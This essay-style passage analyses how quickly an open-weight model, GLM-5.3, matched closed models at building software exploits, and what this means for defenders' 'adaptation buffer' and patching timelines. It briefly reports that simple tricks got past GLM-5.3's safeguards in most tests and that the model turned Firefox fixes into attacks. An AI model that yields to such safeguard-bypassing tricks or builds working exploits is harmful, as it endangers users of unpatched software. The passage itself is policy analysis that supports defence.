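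GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed on Anthropic's own protected models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

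Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had justified restricting its own model by saying that others would soon catch up, so it had some interest in finding that they had. But CAISI had no such interest, and it also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Barry's index rates GLM-5.3 lower, putting it six to seven months behind closed models when its weights came out. That makes it level with the closed models of February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. An index of many hacking tests will naturally differ from a single test of building attacks, and GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview at building attacks but be behind it overall.

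GLM-5.3 was behind Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, at turning flaws in code into working attacks. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai's own results gave GLM-5.3 54.4 per cent on this task and Mythos 5 78 per cent, though GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at confirming flaws, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

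An open model roughly matched Mythos Preview in its most worrying skill within five months, though probably not in everything. The defenders in Project Glasswing had from early April to late August before anyone could download a similar model.

That interval ended with little warning, and sooner than anyone judging the danger by June's best open model would have predicted. GLM-5.2 had come out only two months before GLM-5.3 and was less than half as good at exploiting flaws. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the newer model, that the two share a base model, that all the improvement came from later training, and that the hacking ability grew faster than it had expected. Between the two releases, CAISI tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of building attacks, and Z.ai later reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on the same test.

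### What happened next

By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

A rush of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed later that month, including some in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and GitLab, a service for storing code. People called it "Black October", and Lambert (2026) reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert's best guess was that work to patch the internet had sped up out of public view, and that overstretched security teams were a sign that the system was working.

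That reading seems reasonable, but neither the quiet September nor the busy October is good evidence about GLM-5.3. Disclosures show that somebody, often a defender, found flaws. When a criminal runs an open model on a private server, the victim usually can't tell which model it was, or whether one was used at all.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to stop a capability from spreading permanently will fail because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. A government that tried would have to control more and more people, using smaller and smaller computers to reach the same capability. She would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the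 buffer to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models first.

Pilz, Heim and Brown come to a similar conclusion using an economic argument. The biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, so they can test it and tell governments what is coming. Governments can then build defences, or try to slow the spread of the few capabilities that are too dangerous to prepare for.

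The value of a buffer depends on how fast defenders install fixes. Suppose that half of a program's remaining users install a fix every two months. A buffer of 4.7 months, about as long as the one after Mythos Preview, would protect 80 per cent of them. If it took a year for half to install it, as it might with hospital equipment or factory controls, the same buffer would protect 24 per cent. For a web browser that updates itself, nearly all the benefit comes in the first few weeks, and no delay is long enough to help old equipment that nobody maintains.

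A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. The last step, getting the fix to users, is therefore more urgent than it was when an expert needed weeks to build such an attack.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already closed the gap, so it no longer mattered who was allowed to use Mythos. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks, and Uren thought it was right to assume that the capability had already spread. The claim was premature, because AISI put the best open model that month, GLM-5.2, at the level of closed models from November to February. Defenders still had about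 two months, which is useful to a company with a thousand known flaws to fix. But the assumption was sound advice for everyone else, since a company that started preparing in June was better off than one that waited for proof.

Another criticism is that the buffer favours the defenders the developer selects. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and a small software company or foreign hospital outside it had to rely on others to find flaws in its software. Giving the model to more defenders would have protected more software, but each additional user could leak or misuse it. The case for wider access gets stronger as the buffer nears its end, because a leak would then shorten it by less.

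The approach also works much better for some dangers than for others. Software companies can send out a fix in days. If a model made it much easier to create a dangerous virus, the defences would include vaccines, better ventilation and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, most of which take years to put in place. A lag of four to ten months would be far too short, so governments would have to start before any model had the capability.
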